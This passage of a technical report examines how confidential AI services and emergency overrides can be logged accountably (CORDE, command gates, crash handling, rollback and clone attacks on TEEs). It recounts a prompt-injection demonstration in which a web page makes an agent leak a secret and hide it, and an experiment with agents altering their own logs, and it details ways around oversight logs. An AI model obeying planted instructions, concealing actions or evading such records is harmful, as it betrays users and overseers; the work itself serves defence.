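A provider with no emergency access may be unable to find out why its service misbehaved. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, published in November 2026 by Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues at the company Acompany, describes CORDE (Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement), a system that allows disclosure under set conditions. By default, the service keeps everything derived from a user's data inside protected hardware. Before any of it can leave, a ledger the user can read must contain a declaration of the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason.

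In CORDE, a disclosure is anything that lets the provider or a third party see data derived from a user, such as a summary, search query or diagnostic report. Encrypted replies to the user and stored files that only the service can decrypt are not disclosures. CORDE therefore governs what leaves the service, including what the provider receives for an investigation, but it was not designed for emergency commands.

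OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a narrower way for a provider to check for misuse. It looks for risks across several interactions, although OpenAI keeps no prompts or replies. According to Shiina and colleagues, it releases only predefined safety signals of limited size, and how much these reveal over many reviews is an open question. Such a signal could warn a provider about a problem without explaining it. CORDE allows a full explanation to leave the service, but the user can read it too.

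OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, a confidential-computing service for business customers. It was in closed testing in late November, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI has not revealed how the service works, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell what record, if any, it makes of disclosures.

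### A leak and its investigation

Shiina and colleagues demonstrate CORDE with invented data. A user gives an AI agent a confidential support reference and tells it not to send the reference to any external service. The user then asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction to open a second web address containing the reference and not to mention it. The agent follows the instruction and tells the user only that the café is open from 7 am to 7 pm.

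CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the agent's request could not leave until the ledger contained a declaration of it. The user can look up that declaration and find the reference in the outgoing web address. The declaration also gives the user's number, a number for the outside recipient, and the reason "execute the model-selected external tool".

The user reports the incident to the provider with the reference blacked out. Without opening the conversation, the provider starts an investigation agent inside the protected service, states a reason, and asks for a report of at most 150 words. The agent reads the whole conversation, including the secret, and traces the leak to an instruction in the web page. The service declares the report before releasing it to the provider.

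The report leaves out the secret because the model followed an instruction to do so. CORDE would also have released a report that contained the secret, and the user would have found it in the declaration.

The engineers in the joint-control scenario could likewise ask an investigator what the sealed system had sent to the unknown address, and the next morning the safety body could read exactly what they were told. The engineers might never need to open the activity record, but they would have to trust a model to read it correctly, and the evidence for that is a single demonstration with a planted cause. In that demonstration, Qwen3-32B served as both agent and investigator. Engineers who suspected their own model of misbehaving would want a different one to investigate it.

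### Tracking data inside the program

A TEE does not stop the software inside it from sending data out. CORDE's main program is written in Rust, a programming language with strict rules about how code may copy and reuse data. A library called corde-rs uses those rules to control each user's data:

1. The library wraps an incoming request in a container called a `UserValue`, which carries the user's identity. Ordinary code cannot read or change the contents.
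2. Code that needs the contents unwraps them inside a marked block. Each block can handle only one user's data, and the program refuses to unwrap anyone else's there.
3. The library puts the user's label on everything that comes out of the block.
4. To send something out, the program submits the data, the recipient and a reason to the ledger. It then waits for confirmation that the declaration has become a permanent part of the log.
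5. After the confirmation, the library returns the data in a different container, a `DeclaredValue`, which acts as permission to send it. Only functions that the designers have marked as exits accept this container. The library checks that the recipient matches and gives the exit exactly the contents that the ledger recorded.
6. The exit uses up the permission, because Rust does not let the program copy the container or use it again. Any reply from outside becomes the user's data and needs its own declaration before it can go anywhere else.

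If the ledger does not confirm a declaration, the program never receives a container that an exit will accept.

The label in step 3 also covers indirect clues. Suppose an agent contacts a clinic's website only when a user mentions an illness. The clinic's address might be a fixed part of the program, but the choice to contact it reveals something about the prompt, so the library labels the result of that choice as the user's data.

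Step 6 makes CORDE stricter about repeats than Ryan's protocol, because sending the same data twice takes two declarations.

Labels alone would not stop a function inside the block from writing the data to a file, so a separate program checks the functions that each block calls, including those in outside libraries, and rejects unauthorised writes. The agent program that Shiina and colleagues tested has six blocks with 184 lines of code in total, but the checker had to examine 41,622 low-level statements to follow their calls. All six blocks passed in under eight minutes.

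The checker assumes that the software that runs the language model, the code that identifies users, the store of saved conversations and the code that submits declarations all work correctly. It also does not analyse whether simultaneous requests can interfere with one another. A mistake in any of these could let data out without a declaration, so people still have to review them.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, which logs the data item, recipient, time and details of each disclosure that an agent makes. GAAP uses the log to recognise that information coming back from a recipient may contain private data the recipient was sent earlier. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a TEE produces a signed record of how an AI system assessed a funding application. The record is logged only after it leaves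 the TEE, so a failure between the two steps could let an assessment circulate without a log entry. CORDE prevents this by requiring each disclosure to be declared before it leaves the service.

### Checking that no declaration is missing

The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively from 1. To read them, a user sends the ledger a fresh random number. The ledger replies with a signed statement containing the user's identity, the random number and *n*, the number of the user's latest declaration. Each declaration also comes with signed evidence of its contents, user and position. The user checks the signatures and confirms that declarations 1 to *n* are all present.

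Suppose the safety body is a CORDE user with three declarations, and the developer relays the ledger's answers to it. If the developer withholds the second declaration, the safety body sees a gap. If it withholds the third, the signed statement still gives *n* as 3. The developer could send a statement saved from the previous week, when *n* was 2, but it would contain the wrong random number.

Chaining entries with hashes would not give the same assurance. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for AI assistants that watch a user's screen. Its checking function detects altered or reordered entries, but it accepts an empty log or one with its latest entries removed. The reader of such a log cannot reliably know how many entries to expect.

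CORDE's numbering also means that users don't have to search through everyone else's entries, but they have to trust the ledger's software to number the declarations correctly. Ryan's design doesn't require this trust because the device checks the log's proofs itself. CORDE's inference service, which runs the agent and the model, accepts a confirmation from a ledger in another TEE because remote attestation has identified the ledger's software. A flaw in that TEE or in the ledger's software could therefore produce false confirmations and false totals.

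The prototype's ledger runs on the framework described in *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023), or CCF, which keeps copies of a ledger in several TEEs. CCF normally answers a request before the copies have agreed that the new entry is permanent. CORDE waits for that agreement, because otherwise the service might send data based on an entry that the ledger then lost. CCF can also answer an ordinary read from an out-of-date copy, which might give a user too low a value of *n* even if nobody had cheated. CORDE therefore processes each request to read the log as if it were a new entry, so that the answer includes every declaration committed before the request.

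### One key for each log

A provider could defeat all these checks by running two ledgers with the same approved software. The inference service would write its declarations to one, and the user would read the other. The second ledger would pass attestation, and its report that it held no declarations for that user would be accurate.

CORDE prevents this split view by giving every ledger its own identity. A new ledger generates a key pair inside its TEE, and the private key never leaves the TEE. The public key, *pk*_L, identifies the ledger. Each running copy of the inference service receives one *pk*_L when it starts, cannot change it afterwards, and sends declarations only to a ledger that proves it holds the matching private key.

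Before sending any data, the user's software obtains an attestation from the inference service. It checks that the service is running the expected program and that it reports the expected *pk*_L. When the user later reads the declarations, the software accepts only signatures made with the matching private key or with a key that the private key has certified. This ensures that the user reads the same log that the service writes to.

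Ryan's users detect a split view by comparing root hashes after a decryption. In CORDE, the user checks the log's identity before sending data and can withhold the data if the identity is wrong. Users also don't have to compare their views with one another. Shiina and colleagues point out that each user needs a reliable view only of their own declarations, so a provider could run a separate ledger for each customer. An override log with several readers would need a shared view, so the developer, the safety body and any regulator would all have to check for the same *pk*_L and would need a reliable place to find it, such as a public transparency log.

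Saved conversations could offer a way around the check. The service encrypts them and stores them outside the TEE, and a different copy of the service may open them later while the user is offline. If the provider could connect that copy to another ledger, it could disclose the conversations and declare the disclosure on that ledger, where the user would never look.

CORDE's ledger therefore keeps the key to the conversations and releases it only to a copy of the service that runs the expected program and is bound to that same ledger. The program can encrypt and decrypt conversations with the key but cannot export it. Like Azure's key service, described earlier, the ledger checks which software will receive the key, but it also checks where that software will record its disclosures. In the scenario, this rule could tie the activity record to the override log, although a crash that destroyed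 the ledger could also make the activity record unreadable.

### Measurements and tests

Shiina and colleagues measured the overhead of declarations with AppWorld, a benchmark in which an AI agent completes tasks through simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran each of 723 tasks once with CORDE and once on a similar confidential service without data tracking or declarations. The model ran on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in confidential-computing mode.

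| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Mean tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |

The times differ by 0.44%. The agent failed most tasks in both versions, but its requests, tool calls and final answers were identical in every pair of runs, so CORDE does not seem to have caused the failures.

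The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, for a total of 0.8 seconds per task, and the model took nearly all the remaining time. If a faster model made the same calls in five seconds, declarations would add 16% to that time. Engineers waiting for a single override would not notice a 43-millisecond delay.

In a separate test, a three-node ledger committed about 877 declarations a second, each containing 1 KiB of text. Shiina and colleagues estimate that this would support about 7,300 AppWorld tasks running at once. Sending the ledger more requests at once hardly increased this rate but made declarations take longer. With 64 requests in progress, 95% of declarations finished within 153 milliseconds, compared with 399 milliseconds for 256 requests.

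To test whether the log was complete, they compared it with records kept by the servers that received the agent's tool calls. All 13,402 requests at those servers matched declarations one to one, including the details of each call. Zhao proposes this kind of comparison, and the result is good evidence that ordinary tool calls passed through the ledger. The comparison would miss data that left by another route, such as a file on an outside disk, because the tool servers would never have received it.

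When they deliberately made the ledger reject declarations, the corresponding tool calls and replies to the provider did not go out. In other tests, the software blocked attempts to mix two users' data, send data to the wrong recipient or use one permission twice. The program that reads the log rejected altered, missing and outdated records, and the network connections carried no traffic when the log's identity did not match the expected one.

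Shiina and colleagues say these tests are not a formal security proof. The tests cover failures the designers thought of and do not show how well CORDE would withstand a determined attacker. By contrast, Cheval and colleagues' proof covers every run of a simplified model but no real device. CORDE's evidence about investigations is also much more limited than its evidence about tool calls, because it comes from the café demonstration, which used a ledger with only one node.

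### A provider that fears detection

CORDE relies on the assumption that the provider may want to read private data but will not do so if users could notice. This assumption matters because a user may learn nothing from an accurate declaration. The provider could declare a block of ciphertext that only it can decrypt, or hide a secret in an innocent-looking report. Shiina and colleagues assume that it will avoid such tricks because the evidence would stay in the ledger for someone to examine later.

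That is plausible for a company that depends on its customers' trust, but less so for an employee who is about to leave and wants one file. In the scenario, an engineer could declare an encrypted archive with the reason "diagnostics". The safety body would see that something had left and how large it was, but would have to demand the key to learn more.

The provider could also make the ledger unreadable, and a user cannot always tell an attack from an accidental crash. CORDE treats keeping the records available as part of the provider's responsibility, and assumes that the provider would avoid causing errors visible to users.

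CORDE also assumes that the TEEs work, that their manufacturers attest honestly, and that someone the users trust reviews the source code. It requires that nobody copies the ledger's running state or returns it to an earlier point, because a ledger restored to the moment before a declaration would sign a total that omitted that declaration. The design does not cover leaks through timing or the processor's internal behaviour, or what recipients do with the data.

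CORDE also needs a reliable way to identify users, because the ledger files each declaration under the user whose data it contains. If the developer could reassign the safety body's test questions to another account, any declaration of those questions would go to that account, and the safety body's list would still run from 1 to *n* without a gap.

### Using declarations as override records

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* does not discuss overrides, so what follows is an inference from its design. Much of the mechanism would also work for overrides. The engineers could not receive anything until the ledger had recorded it, each permission would work once, and the safety body could check that its list of declarations was complete. The declaration would also give the safety body the exact text the engineers received, whereas an entry in Ryan's log identifies only the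 file they asked to open. Like any log entry, the declaration would not prove that the act itself took place.

The declaration lacks several parts of an override record:

| An override record should show | The published sample declaration contains |
|---|---|
| Who asked for access | The affected user and the recipient, but not the person who asked |
| What they asked for | The exact contents |
| When | No time |
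| The stated reason | Free text, which may be the same for every tool call |

The names and times would be easy to add, as long as the service checked them. Recording exact contents would be awkward for large files. For example, an override that released the model's weights would put another complete copy of them in the ledger, so recording a hash would be more practical.

The larger problem is that, in CORDE, only the user whose data left the service can read the record, along with the provider if the provider received the data. Regulators cannot read it, nor can other customers who might want to know how often the provider investigates people. If the developer were the registered user for the activity record, its engineers could open that record, and only the developer could read the declaration.

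Registering both parties as users would not solve this. The activity record probably mixes the developer's data with the safety body's questions, and CORDE's designers do not consider combining data from several users.

A user can show a declaration to an outsider, who can verify the signatures with *pk*_L. In the grant-evaluation design, anyone with a signed record and the necessary reference data can also verify that record. But in both cases someone must first give the outsider the declaration or record, and the developer would have little reason to share one that embarrassed it.

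CORDE already contains a possible solution. The ledger gives every declaration addressed to the provider a second number, which marks its position in a list of everything the provider has received from any user. It commits both numbers together, so the declaration cannot appear in only one list. If the safety body or a regulator could read the provider's list, it would have a complete, numbered register of disclosures to the developer.

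As the design stands, that reader would also see the contents of every disclosure, including other people's private data. The ledger could instead show the contents only to the affected user and give outside readers a hash, the requester's name, the time and the reason. Green and colleagues similarly publish selected facts about a warrant but keep its targets secret.

The parties would also have to stop the developer from changing the reading rules on its own. *Confidential Consortium Framework* describes a ledger whose members propose and vote on changes, and whose public records include their signed proposals and votes. The developer and the safety body could both be members and require both votes for any change.

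Even with these additions, the ledger would record only information that leaves the service. An engineer could order the sealed system to delete its activity record, and CORDE would not require a declaration because that command discloses nothing.

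## Recording a privileged command before it runs

Ryan's device can enforce its logging rule because a ciphertext is useless without the key, and the key never leaves the device. Commands have no such barrier. Anyone can type "Delete the activity record", and the command takes effect if a machine that can carry it out accepts it. That machine may take commands from a web console, a remote login and a keyboard in the data centre. Log-before-act therefore needs a gate, a component that refuses every command without a valid receipt from the log, and the machine must accept commands only through that gate.

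Commands also change the system's state, so running one twice might delete two records or give someone a second half-hour of access, whereas decrypting a file twice just gives the requester the same data again. Before retrying a command after a crash, the engineers need to know whether it already ran.

Suppose nobody at the developer normally has administrator access to the sealed system, and during an emergency the engineers want to run the command "restore administrator access for 30 minutes". The designs below come from work on AI agents and don't address emergency overrides, so applying them to this command is an inference.

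### Closing the other routes

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that manage cloud computers. The gate protects a machine only if every route to it enforces the same check. The operator therefore has to find and restrict direct programming interfaces, remote sessions, administrators' tools and any access tokens that programs have inherited. He and Yu's bypass test covered three routes to a simulated target.

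Such inventories are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks what AI agents do with their tools. Its author first claimed that all 123 routes from an agent to the system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a count on a running machine found 59 routes, 43 of which passed through one.

Removing credentials is safer than relying on a list. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to stop an agent from bypassing a gateway. The weakest is to scan the agent's settings for tools that duplicate the gateway's. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it cannot log in. In the scenario, the only administrator credential would be on the gate rather than on the engineers' laptops.

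*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines the credentials and the log in one component, which signs an agent's calls to outside services and records each call it approves or refuses. It periodically registers a hash of its latest records with a transparency service. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, appear in the log only if the agent's own software reports them.

The command in the scenario itself opens a way around the gate. Once the engineers have administrator access, they can type any number of commands directly into the machine for half an hour, and the log will still contain only one entry. They could also create a second account that keeps working after the first one expires, or switch the gate off. The safety body should therefore ask for the whole session to pass through the gate, with a log entry for each command. It might be better to avoid general administrator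 access and log narrower commands, such as "show current network connections".

### Binding an entry to one exact command

An entry that reads only "restore administrator access" could refer to any machine, any account and any length of time. He and Yu give the example of an agent that has approval to take a test machine out of service but presents that permission with a production database as the target. If the gate checks only that a permission exists, the agent takes the database offline.

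The gate has to compare the whole command with the entry. Muruaga does this with an approval token that contains a hash of the action's type, target and parameters. Changing any of them changes the hash, and the token works only once. An override entry for the engineers' command would need at least these fields:

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Restore administrator access | The engineers could run a different command |
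| Target | Sealed system 4 | They could open another machine |
| Account | One named engineer | Anyone could receive the access |
| Duration | 30 minutes | The access could last 30 days |
| Request number | 4471 | They could use the entry again |

The requester's name and reason belong in the entry too, although they don't change what the command does.

The software also has to encode these fields unambiguously before hashing them. If it ran the numbers together, "system 1 for 12 minutes" and "system 11 for 2 minutes" would both become 112 and have the same hash. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, avoids this by putting the fields in a fixed order and recording the length of each. Names can be ambiguous as well. He and Yu give each machine an identity that distinguishes it from an earlier machine with the same name, so permission granted for the old machine can't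 apply to its replacement.

Draft standards don't always require this much detail. Zhao notes that AIMS, a 2026 internet draft on AI agents' identities, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

### RuntimeGuard-AI V2: when an entry is safe to act on

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before copying it to the disk. If the power fails before then, the data is lost. A gate that runs a command immediately after writing the log entry could therefore lose the entry even though the command ran.

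Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, deals with this gap. It checks requests to an AI system against a policy, records each decision, and tells the caller whether the record would survive a crash. The steps are:

1. The program evaluates the request against the policy.
2. It gives the decision the next number in sequence, and computes hashes that tie the record to the request and to the exact text of the policy.
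3. It appends the record to a log file.
4. In its two durable modes, it waits for the operating system to confirm that the record has reached storage.
5. It signs a receipt, which includes whether the record is durable, and returns it with the decision.

If the third or fourth step fails, the program stops instead of skipping a number. When it restarts, it discards an incomplete final record but does not continue if an earlier record is damaged or missing.

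Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four requests in progress at a time and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Record possibly still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record's data on disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Record's data and file details on disk | 16.0 ms | 244 |

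Waiting for the disk makes each request more than a hundred times slower. Much of that time is spent queueing, because the program writes one record at a time to keep them in order. With a single request in progress, the median falls to about 4 ms. Engineers running one override would not notice either delay. Muruaga reports authorization in 0.24 ms or less for 99% of requests, but that figure excludes the time needed to write to the evidence store.

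The log is local. A separate process groups the records into Merkle trees and signs each root, which takes 97 ms for 100,000 records. An auditor who has obtained the right public key elsewhere can check them. Because there is no public log and there are no witnesses, whoever controls the signing key could leave out records that are not yet in a tree, or show different auditors different versions of the log (a split view).

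The design also requires trust in the policy, the running program, the computer's storage and the signing keys, and it does not protect against an administrator who replaces all of them together. A caller can also bypass the check, because RuntimeGuard-AI V2 returns a decision but does not enforce it. In the scenario, the gate would have to require a durable receipt before using the administrator credential. That receipt would show only that the entry was on the developer's disk, so the safety body would want the gate to wait for an outside log as well.

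### PunkGo: a log of what agents report

The PunkGo kernel, the Merkle log for personal computers that Zhang built, seems closer to a gate because every action that it accepts goes through the same sequence:

1. Check that the agent may perform this type of action on this target.
2. Calculate the action's cost in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do.
3. Reserve that amount.
4. Check that the submission contains the required information.
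5. Charge the agent.
6. Append the event to the log.
7. Return a receipt with the event's position and hash.

None of the seven steps runs a command. Zhang calls the kernel a committer, not an executor. An agent runs a command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output to the kernel. The kernel checks the format of this information but not whether it is true. An agent that ran a command and never reported it would leave no entry. PunkGo's completeness guarantee therefore covers only submissions to the kernel.

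PunkGo has a second path for actions that need a person's approval. The kernel stops the action during the first step, adds a "hold request" to the log and waits. If the person approves, the kernel puts the original submission through the sequence again. This is nearly log-before-act, since the request is in the log before anyone approves it. However, a submission for a command must already contain the hash of its output, so the command has apparently run before the person sees the request. To use this path for an override, the kernel would have to accept a request with no result, and the gate would have to run the command only after approval.

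The kernel also doesn't record actions it rejects in the first step. In one of Zhang's tests, agents submitted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and the log contained the other 15. The safety body would probably want to know about failed attempts to get administrator access, which Agent Authenticator does record.

Zhang took the measurements on a desktop computer with an Intel processor. The median time per action was 0.7 to 1.3 ms, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. Stopping an action for approval took 0.75 ms and processing the approval took 2.2 ms, excluding the time the person took to respond. Producing an inclusion proof was slower, at 19 ms for a log of 10,000 entries, because the software loads every hash in the tree first.

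This log is local too. Zhang assumes that the kernel and the hardware work correctly and treats the agents as untrusted. Someone with full administrator rights could stop the kernel, edit the stored events and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed root hashes for publication elsewhere, but somebody outside has to keep and compare them. The engineers' command would give them the rights they need to rewrite the log, so the entry, or at least a root hash that covers it, has to leave the machine before the command runs.

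### Three crashes

Suppose the parties build a gate that writes the engineers' request to an outside log, waits for a durable receipt, runs the command, and then writes a second entry with the outcome. The gate could crash at any point.

| When the gate crashes | Did the engineers get access? | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request entry | No | Nothing |
| After the request entry but before the command | No | The request |
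| After the command but before the outcome entry | Yes | The request |

If the log has no entry for a command, a reviewer can conclude that the command did not run through the gate, because the gate waits for the durable receipt before acting. If the gate acted while the entry was still in memory, a power failure could erase the entry after the engineers got access, and the log would look as if the command had never run.

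The other two crashes leave identical logs, so no reviewer can tell from the log whether the engineers got access. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents across many machines, states more generally that a journal can't show whether an unrecorded outside operation took effect. After a crash, the agent software described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) labels any call without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating", even if the call never started.

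The outcome entry can't remove this uncertainty, because the gate can only write it after the command has run. But it makes a request without an outcome unusual, so the reviewer knows which overrides to investigate. If the gate logged only requests, every override would leave the same kind of record, whether the command had succeeded, failed or never started. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) makes this argument for financial firms, where a crash leaves a tool call marked as invoked but not completed, rather than a gap in the log.

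The outcome entry should identify its request, and preferably the machine that carried out the command should sign the entry. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, use a signed reference to tie a later event to an earlier logged one. They also require a receipt signed by the receiver to show that a message arrived, rather than inferring this from a log entry.

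Access that lasts 30 minutes should have one log entry confirming that it started and another confirming that it ended. The machine itself should enforce the time limit, because the gate may crash during the session and never send the command that ends it.

### Why each request needs its own number

After either of the last two crashes, the reviewer has to inspect the sealed system. Looking for an active administrator account may not be enough, because by morning an account that expired after 30 minutes could look the same as one that nobody ever opened. The system needs to keep its own list of the numbers of the requests it has carried out, and to save each number together with the change so that a crash can't leave one without the other. The reviewer can then check the list for 4471, which will be there if the engineers had access.

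The number also makes it safe for the gate to send request 4471 again. If the first attempt never reached the system, the command runs now. If it did, the system returns the earlier result for that number without opening the account again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves that, in general, repeating a request under the same number until an answer arrives makes it take effect exactly once, provided the receiving service carries out each numbered request at most once and returns the original result for repeats. The system should count the 30 minutes from when it first ran the command, or a retry could extend the access. It should also reject a repeat of request 4471 if the details have changed, as RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does.

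Some machines can't recognise request numbers. He and Yu's gateway treats a permission as used even if the outcome is unknown, so engineers can't reuse it when a reply is lost. They would have to check the system and, if necessary, log a new request. That could delay them in an emergency, but it prevents one log entry from covering two grants of access.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these safeguards by deliberately crashing an agent system that sent actions to a simulated service. Each set of tests ran on both Windows and Linux, and these counts apply to each:

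- When the system crashed and then repeated an action, the three simpler versions each duplicated the effect in 117 of 200 cases. The full version, with a ledger, request numbers and a check of the service after a crash, never did.
- Without the check, the system still caused no duplicates, but all 100 crashes that followed an effect left the outcome unknown.
- Without the ledger and the functions that depend on it, the system recovered in 200 of 300 cases, compared with all 300 for the full version.

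Request numbers prevent duplicates but don't show a reviewer what happened. The full version handled actions at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. When Xu made its evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 cases stayed unresolved because the system does not mark an action as finished without evidence. The tests used one computer and a service that handled the request numbers correctly, so results on a real machine might be worse.

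### Checking a claim that the log is complete

Suppose the developer tells the safety body that its override log is complete. Zhao would first make the claim specific enough to check, such as "Every grant of administrator access to sealed system 4 in March has an earlier entry naming the same account and duration." The parties should also agree in advance which records would settle the claim, who writes them, and how to decide whether the claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable.

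Zhao proves that the developer's own log can never support a claim that the log is complete. If engineers got access twice in March and logged both requests, the log would look the same as if they had also got access a third time by a route that avoided the gate. A reviewer who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. Either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of them, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

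Neither signatures, chained hashes nor root hashes held by outsiders would reveal the third grant. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log of external emails passes every check but lists only three messages, while the mail gateway's log lists four.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the same weakness in real software. They modified an AI coding agent to omit replies from its own log or add invented ones, and the log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used program, failed to record some of the model's tool calls without being modified to do so. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

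When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, a panel of people who read the records noticed 37% of the alterations. One AI model noticed 85%, but it also raised false alarms about 42% of the unaltered records. A second log, kept outside the agent's software, recorded every message to the model and every action on the surrounding system. Comparing it with the agent's own log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records.

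For administrator access, the sealed system itself could produce the second record by reporting every account change to a server that the safety body controls. It would have to send each report immediately, since an engineer with administrator rights could alter anything still on the machine. The safety body could then compare the two records. An account change with no override entry would mean someone had bypassed the gate, and an entry with no account change would mean the command had never taken effect.

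A single unexplained account change contradicts the developer's claim, provided the override log has lost no entries. Supporting the claim is harder, because it requires a second record that no grant of access can bypass. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a design in which such a record can fail. The services an agent uses sign receipts for its actions and put them in a public log, but the log's operator can withhold receipts, and some services may issue none. An owner who finds the log empty can't tell whether the agent did nothing or used services that issue no receipts. Numbering the sealed system's reports consecutively, as in CORDE's ledger, would at least reveal a missing report.

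## Rollback: restoring the hardware to an earlier state

The designs described so far depend on state stored by machines. Ryan's device stores the last root hash it accepted, CORDE's ledger stores the number of declarations it has recorded for each user, and a gate for commands stores the request numbers it has used. A rollback restores such a machine to an earlier, once valid state, so that it loses everything recorded since. An attacker can do this with an old copy of the machine's saved state, without stealing a key or forging a signature.

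A TEE keeps its sealed state in ordinary storage, which the operator controls. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, point out that a restarted TEE can check whether it wrote the saved state itself, but not whether that state is the most recent. A signature depends only on the key and the signed data, and neither changes when the TEE saves a newer version, so an old copy still passes the check. A date in the copy would show when the TEE saved it, but nothing inside a copy can show that no later copy exists.

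*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which lets users recover backed-up keys with a short PIN and counts wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again. If the developer and the safety body limited overrides to two a month, the developer could get round the limit by restoring an old count too.

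### A device restored from 100 entries to 90

Suppose the override device last accepted a log with 100 entries, and entry 97 was an engineer's request to open the safety body's test questions. The developer has kept a sealed copy of the device's state from when the log had 90 entries, and now restarts the device with that copy. Most of the checks described earlier still pass:

| Check | Result after the rollback |
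|---|---|
| Does the saved state decrypt, with a valid signature? | Yes, because the device really did write it |
| Does remote attestation show the right software? | Yes, because the software has not changed |
| Does the log extend the root hash in the device's memory? | Yes, for any log that begins with the same 90 entries |
| Is a new request in the log? | Yes, if someone has entered it |
| Will the device sign its root hash with a fresh random number? | Yes, but the root hash no longer covers entry 97 |
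| Does the log extend a 100-entry root hash that the device signed earlier? | No, if anyone has changed entry 97 |

A log keeper that cooperates with the developer can replace entries 91 to 100 with ten new ones that leave out the request for the test questions. The device accepts them because they extend the 90 entries that its restored state covers. The next morning it signs a root hash that matches the log the safety body reads, which has no record of the override. The safety body can therefore no longer conclude that every decryption has an entry in the log whose root hash the device signs.

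An honest log keeper would not rewrite the entries, so the record of the override would survive. But the rollback would erase the device's own record of having acted on entry 97, so the engineer could use that request again even if the device was built to accept each request only once.

Only the last check in the table exposes the rollback. The safety body must have saved the root hash the device signed when the log had 100 entries. It then asks the log keeper for a consistency proof from that root hash to the current one. The log keeper can't produce the proof because entry 97 is different.

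Comparing the device only with the current log is less reliable. Suppose the log keeper is honest and the restored device signs the 90-entry root hash. The signature passes Ryan's check, which allows the device to be behind the log. The safety body would notice the rollback only by looking at the device's earlier signatures, since an undisturbed device never signs a 90-entry root hash after a 100-entry one.

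Even this comparison can miss an override if the device is restored before the next check. If the safety body checks every morning, the developer could use the override and restore the device on the same night. The newest signature in the safety body's files would then cover 90 entries or fewer, and everything would appear consistent. Witnesses could close this gap if the device rejected any root hash they hadn't signed, because they would have a record of the branch containing the override. This would require that nobody could roll back the witnesses' records.

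### Cloned devices

A developer can also start two copies of the device from the same sealed state. One copy follows the public log and answers the safety body's questions, while the other follows a hidden branch and decrypts the test questions. Neither copy returns to an earlier state, so a rule against rollback doesn't help unless the copies share a memory.

Both copies hold the same signing key, so a signature doesn't show which copy produced it. Two signed root hashes with no consistency proof between them in either direction would reveal the clone. The developer can avoid detection by sending all the safety body's questions to the copy that follows the public log.

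Encrypting the saved state with a key unique to one chip stops another machine from opening it, but may not prevent the operator from running two copies of the program on the same machine. Cloning is even easier if a key service gives the key to any machine with the right software. A reliable defence requires every copy to check the same external memory before each decryption, not only at startup.

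### How a monotonic counter works

A monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up, can provide that memory. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) describes the usual method. The device hashes all the state it needs to keep into one value, combines that with the counter's value, and signs the result. When it restarts, it accepts a saved copy only if the signature is valid and the counter value in the copy matches the hardware counter.

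In the example, the copy with the 90-entry root hash might carry the number 40 and the copy with the 100-entry root hash the number 41. The hardware counter stands at 41, so the device refuses the older copy. The counter also stops clones that share it, if each one checks it before decrypting. Once one clone has moved the counter to 42, the other clone's state is out of date.

The saved state is on a disk and the counter is in a chip, so the device can't update both at the same instant. If it advances the counter first and loses power before saving the new state, the counter is at 42 but the newest copy on the disk is numbered 41. No copy will ever match again, and the device is locked out of its own decryption key. It can't accept a copy that is one step behind, because then anyone could roll it back by one step.

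Saving the new state first is safer. If the power fails before the counter advances, the disk has copies numbered 41 and 42 and the hardware counter is still at 41, so the device can restart from the older copy. Nothing is lost as long as the device decrypts only after the counter has advanced.

However, the unused copy numbered 42 is still on the disk, and a dishonest operator can exploit it:

1. The device saves a copy numbered 42 that follows the public log. The operator cuts the power before the counter advances.
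2. The device restarts from copy 41. This time it receives the branch that contains the hidden override. It saves another copy numbered 42, advances the counter to 42 and decrypts the test questions.
3. The operator restarts the device with the copy from step 1. Its number matches the counter, and it contains no record of the override.

### Ariadne

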